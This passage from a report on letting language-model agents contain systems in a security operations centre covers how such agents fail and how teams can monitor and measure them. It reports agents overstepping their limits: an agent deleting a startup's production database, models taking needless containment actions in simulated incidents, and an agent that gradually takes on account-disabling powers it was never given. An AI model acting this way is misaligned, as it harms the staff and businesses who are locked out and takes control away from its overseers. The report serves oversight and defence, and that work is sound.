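The organisation should also decide when to suspend the agent's authority during an incident. NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) advises defining "conditions for disabling AI autonomy during risk response", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence*. One condition could be evidence that the attacker controls an account or data source the agent relies on. The record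 should name a person on every shift who can switch the agent back to L2 without calling a meeting.

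## How delegated containment goes wrong and how to notice

No vendor or operator appears to have published a case in which a language-model agent wrongly contained a system in live business use. This is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because few organisations are known to have given these agents containment authority, and those that have do not publish how many actions their staff reversed. A mistaken suspension usually leads to a help desk call rather than a public statement. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies issued practices in October 2026 that cover reporting such incidents, but the practices are voluntary.

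Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) describes a survey of 536 security professionals in which 63 per cent reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including false positives and confident but wrong answers. The figure combines detection with response, so it does not measure how many of these errors locked anyone out.

### Incidents that are easy to confuse with this one

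AT&T Cybersecurity's *Stories from the SOC* describes a mistake made by older automation. One evening, a SentinelOne endpoint tool stopped and quarantined a program on a customer's server because the program seemed to be evading detection. The business depended on that program, which had run on the server for months. The customer complained the next morning. AT&T could not explain why the tool had changed its assessment, because SentinelOne keeps the tool's logic secret.

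Language-model agents have also damaged production systems while doing work other than containment. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that an agent deleted the database of the startup PocketOS while trying to fix a mismatched credential. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) links some outages in November 2026 to a different cause, patches that IT teams had rushed out for security flaws found by AI.

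Most vendor examples of agents isolating the wrong server are hypothetical, but they are useful for working out what to watch for, especially alongside tests and the track record of older tools.

### A correct verdict with too large a response

Suppose the server in the stolen-password case also runs payroll. The agent correctly concludes that an attacker is copying files, and it isolates the server on payday. Suspending the account and ending its sessions would probably have been enough. Cohen's *Agentic AI Security Guardrails*, a guide from the security automation company Torq, gives a similar hypothetical example in which an agent isolates a production database after one genuine alert, without checking how much of the organisation depends on it.

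Some malicious activity needs no containment. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agent that drafts verdicts in a working SOC. In seven cases the agent drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the case as benign. Some of the disagreement was over traffic that the network had already blocked, so the analysts had nothing left to do. A playbook triggered by the agent's verdict could have isolated the machine anyway.

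Agents may also contain the right target and then take containment actions they shouldn't. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45 to 82.5 per cent of incidents, depending on the model. They took roughly half or more of their containment actions without first looking up trusted evidence about the target. These rates are a poor guide to current products, because newer models have replaced these four and because the instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The test does show that a model can identify attacks well and still fail to limit its response.

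This failure shows up when staff grade a case as a real attack but reverse or narrow the agent's containment. A team can find such cases only if it grades the agent's verdict and action separately.

One remedy is to make the agent justify the size of its response. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark* (2026) proposes a test in which an agent must weigh data security against availability and business continuity, and predict what would happen if it did nothing. A team could ask for the same explanation in live cases, along with the smallest action that would stop the attack. *SENTINEL-RL* proposes trying each command in a simulated copy of the network first. This could stop an agent from isolating the only working DNS server, which other machines need to find addresses. But the simulation won't reveal a dependency missing from the copy, so the team still needs a fixed list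 of protected machines.

### A false verdict on a critical account or server

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, describe two invented examples. In the first, a critical server renames large numbers of files as part of an approved migration. An agent mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server, which disrupts a service that customers use. In the second, maintenance leaves a clock slightly wrong, so the time-based codes that employees enter at sign-in stop working. The agent mistakes the burst of failed sign-ins for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation.

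In both examples the agent did not know about planned work. A team should suspect this cause if several containments soon follow a change, or if the people locked out have little in common except the system that changed. Kang and colleagues would have the agent ask for approval whenever information about planned changes is missing or out of date. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before isolation, and two people's approval before the agent revokes credentials that widely. For failed sign-ins, the agent could use milder measures such as slowing repeated attempts. These safeguards would slow the defence against attackers during maintenance, so somebody needs to be on call then.

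The evidence an agent cites can also reveal a false verdict. In the one clear error among the seven cases above, the alert included a link to background information about a piece of malware. The agent treated the link as evidence, although nothing connected that malware to the machine and the agent had written in its own draft that it found no matching activity there. A playbook could block containment unless at least one piece of evidence names the account or machine to be contained.

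Error rates also differ between kinds of alert. In tests reported in *SIR-Bench* (2026), an incident-investigation agent correctly rejected 83 per cent of false alarms about misconfigured systems but only 61 per cent of those about password guessing. Password-guessing alerts are likely to lead to an account suspension, so an average across all alerts would make this agent look safer with accounts than it is. Even if a system met the 99 per cent precision Microsoft sets for its automatic device isolation, about one in every 100 machines it isolated would be healthy, and one of those could be critical.

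Attackers may cause some false verdicts deliberately, by trying to provoke containment or influence what an agent reads. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports SANS Institute research warning that attackers could, in certain conditions, turn Microsoft's automatic containment against an organisation's own accounts. Microsoft's system is not a language-model agent. A team reviewing a wrong suspension should therefore ask whether anyone benefited from it.

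### Permissions that outgrow the grant

In Cohen's hypothetical example, an organisation installs an agent to sort phishing reports, and the agent gradually starts disabling accounts as well. Nobody notices until it locks out an executive during a board presentation. Cohen calls this gradual expansion of an agent's role the most common failure in production but gives no figures.

The best figures on standing permissions come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. SOC engineers may be more careful than developers working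 on their own projects, but they have the same reason to write such rules, which is to stop the interruptions.

In a SOC, an engineer might remove the approval requirement from an isolation action during a busy week and forget to restore it. The clearest sign is a logged action that the written grant does not cover, but by then the agent has already used the extra permission. It is better to compare the agent's current permissions with the grant before that happens.

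Addington (2026), in *The AI SOC’s Hardest Year*, recommends a quarterly review of a written table of the agent's authority. That schedule suits decisions about what the agent should be allowed to do, but a script can check every night whether its actual permissions still match the table. The team can also try a forbidden action under the agent's identity, such as suspending a spare administrator account, and confirm that the identity system blocks it.

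### Reviewers who approve without reading

Developers approve 97 per cent of its coding agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company tested whether people would notice a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers blocked the command. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to argue for its automatic checker. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a security analyst might do better.

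In a Microsoft trial with 167 security analysts, Bono (2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*) planted wrong verdicts among a phishing triage agent's correct ones and measured how often analysts repeated those errors.

| Planted error | Analysts who saw the agent's verdict | Analysts working without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent called a malicious email harmless | 46% missed it | 17% missed it |
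| Agent called a harmless email malicious | 54% missed it | 48% missed it |

The second row matters more for approving containment. Both groups wrongly called about half of these harmless emails malicious. If analysts judged suspensions equally badly, requiring their approval would prevent only about half of the mistaken ones. The difference between the groups is small enough to be chance, and Bono concludes that analysts do not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts. The first row matters for missed attacks, because analysts who see a mistaken "harmless" verdict become much less likely to catch the error.

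Signs of careless approval include decisions made within seconds, an approval rate close to 100 per cent, and reviews that take no longer for a server than for a laptop. A stronger check is to occasionally insert a false proposal to contain a spare machine and count how many reviewers decline it.

Several changes could help:

- **Let the reviewer decide first.** Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) finds that people rely less on an AI's advice when they must reach their own answer before seeing it. This takes time, so it suits servers and administrators' accounts better than laptops.
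- **Make declining easy.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. Declining an isolation should take no more clicks than approving it.
- **Ask fewer, larger questions.** Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the coding agent presents but only 3 per cent of single requests. They may reject plans for reasons other than safety, but one request covering the whole response to an incident would at least give the analyst something to think about.

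### An undo step that fails or comes too late

In the AT&T case, staff may have been able to restore the program quickly, but the customer did not report the problem until morning. The remedy is to notify whoever is responsible for a system, as well as the SOC, as soon as an agent contains it.

Staff can also undo only part of a response. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* describes two Microsoft actions with similar names. "Isolate" makes the suspect computer cut itself off, while "contain" makes the organisation's other computers block communication with it. If both apply, staff who reverse the isolation but forget the containment may think the computer is back when colleagues still cannot reach it.

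SENTINEL-RL's design requires the agent to write a reversal script for every action and attach it to the incident, where an analyst can run it with one click. That saves time if the script works, but an agent that misunderstands the system may get the script wrong as well as the action. The team's reversal tests should therefore include these scripts, and staff should close a reversal only when the affected person confirms that everything works again.

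Another safeguard is a time limit. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, Microsoft's automatic isolation ends after a set period. This restores an employee's network access if analysts forget to release the laptop. It could also reconnect an infected laptop that nobody has cleaned, so the system should alert an analyst before the limit expires.

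Kang and colleagues propose suspending an agent's authority if a rehearsed reversal fails or takes too long. They time the reversal from when it starts, which is useful for testing the procedure but leaves out the hours before anyone notices the mistake. Live cases should be timed from when the agent contains the system.

### What to log and count

For each containment action, the log should record the alert, the evidence the agent used, its verdict and confidence, the exact command and target, and who or what approved the action. It should also record the model and policy versions and any later reversal. Kang and colleagues propose keeping these records where the agent cannot alter them. Addington wants organisations to be able to replay a decision. A language model may give a different answer when the decision is replayed, so the team should save the original output too.

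A monthly report then needs six measures:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Actions by type | Separately for each action and kind of target |
| Share approved | Actions a person approved beforehand, divided by all actions |
| Share reversed | Actions that staff undid because they were wrong, divided by all actions |
| Time to reversal | From the containment until the affected people can work again |
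| Business hours lost | People affected by wrong actions, multiplied by the working hours each lost |
| Missed attacks | Real attacks that the agent called harmless |

The share of containment actions later reversed should exclude accounts that staff restored after dealing with a real attack. This measure understates mistakes that nobody can undo, such as ending the wrong person's session, which is one reason to count lost hours too.

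Missed attacks are the hardest to count because nobody complains about them. SecurityBrief UK suggests finding them by reviewing low-severity alerts that the system closed and by searching for attackers without waiting for an alert. As in shadow running, reviewers should reach their own verdict before seeing the agent's.

### A fast month with one expensive mistake

In an invented example, an agent takes 200 containment actions in a month. It carries out 190 by itself in one minute each, and the other 10 wait for approval and take 20 minutes each. The SOC reports the average containment time to the board, which is just under two minutes.

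| Action | Taken | Approved first | Reversed | Average time to reversal | Business hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End sessions | 150 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable | 2 |
| Suspend an account | 40 | 8 | 5 | 2 hours | 10 |
| Isolate a laptop | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 hours | 6 |
| Isolate a server | 1 | 0 | 1 | 14 hours | 480 |
| **Total** | **200** | **10** | **8** | **3.75 hours** | **498** |

The one server processed warehouse orders and was missing from the list of protected machines. The agent isolated it at six in the evening, and staff restored it at eight the next morning. As a result, 60 night-shift workers each lost eight hours of work. This mistake caused 96 per cent of the lost hours, but only 4 per cent of containment actions were reversed. It also slightly lowered the average containment time, because the agent isolated the server in one minute.

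The average also leaves out every attack the agent missed. Suppose the agent called 6,000 alerts harmless that month, and analysts recheck 300 of them at random and find one real attack. That suggests the agent missed about 20 attacks, but with only one found, the true number could plausibly be from one to about 110. The team would need to recheck more alerts before telling the board how many attacks the agent misses.

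The agent may still have done more good than harm. At $50 an hour, the lost time cost about $25,000, not counting late orders, and stopping one serious attack could save more than that. But nearly all the cost came from one kind of action. The team should protect the order server and require approval for isolating any server, while letting the agent keep ending sessions on its own.
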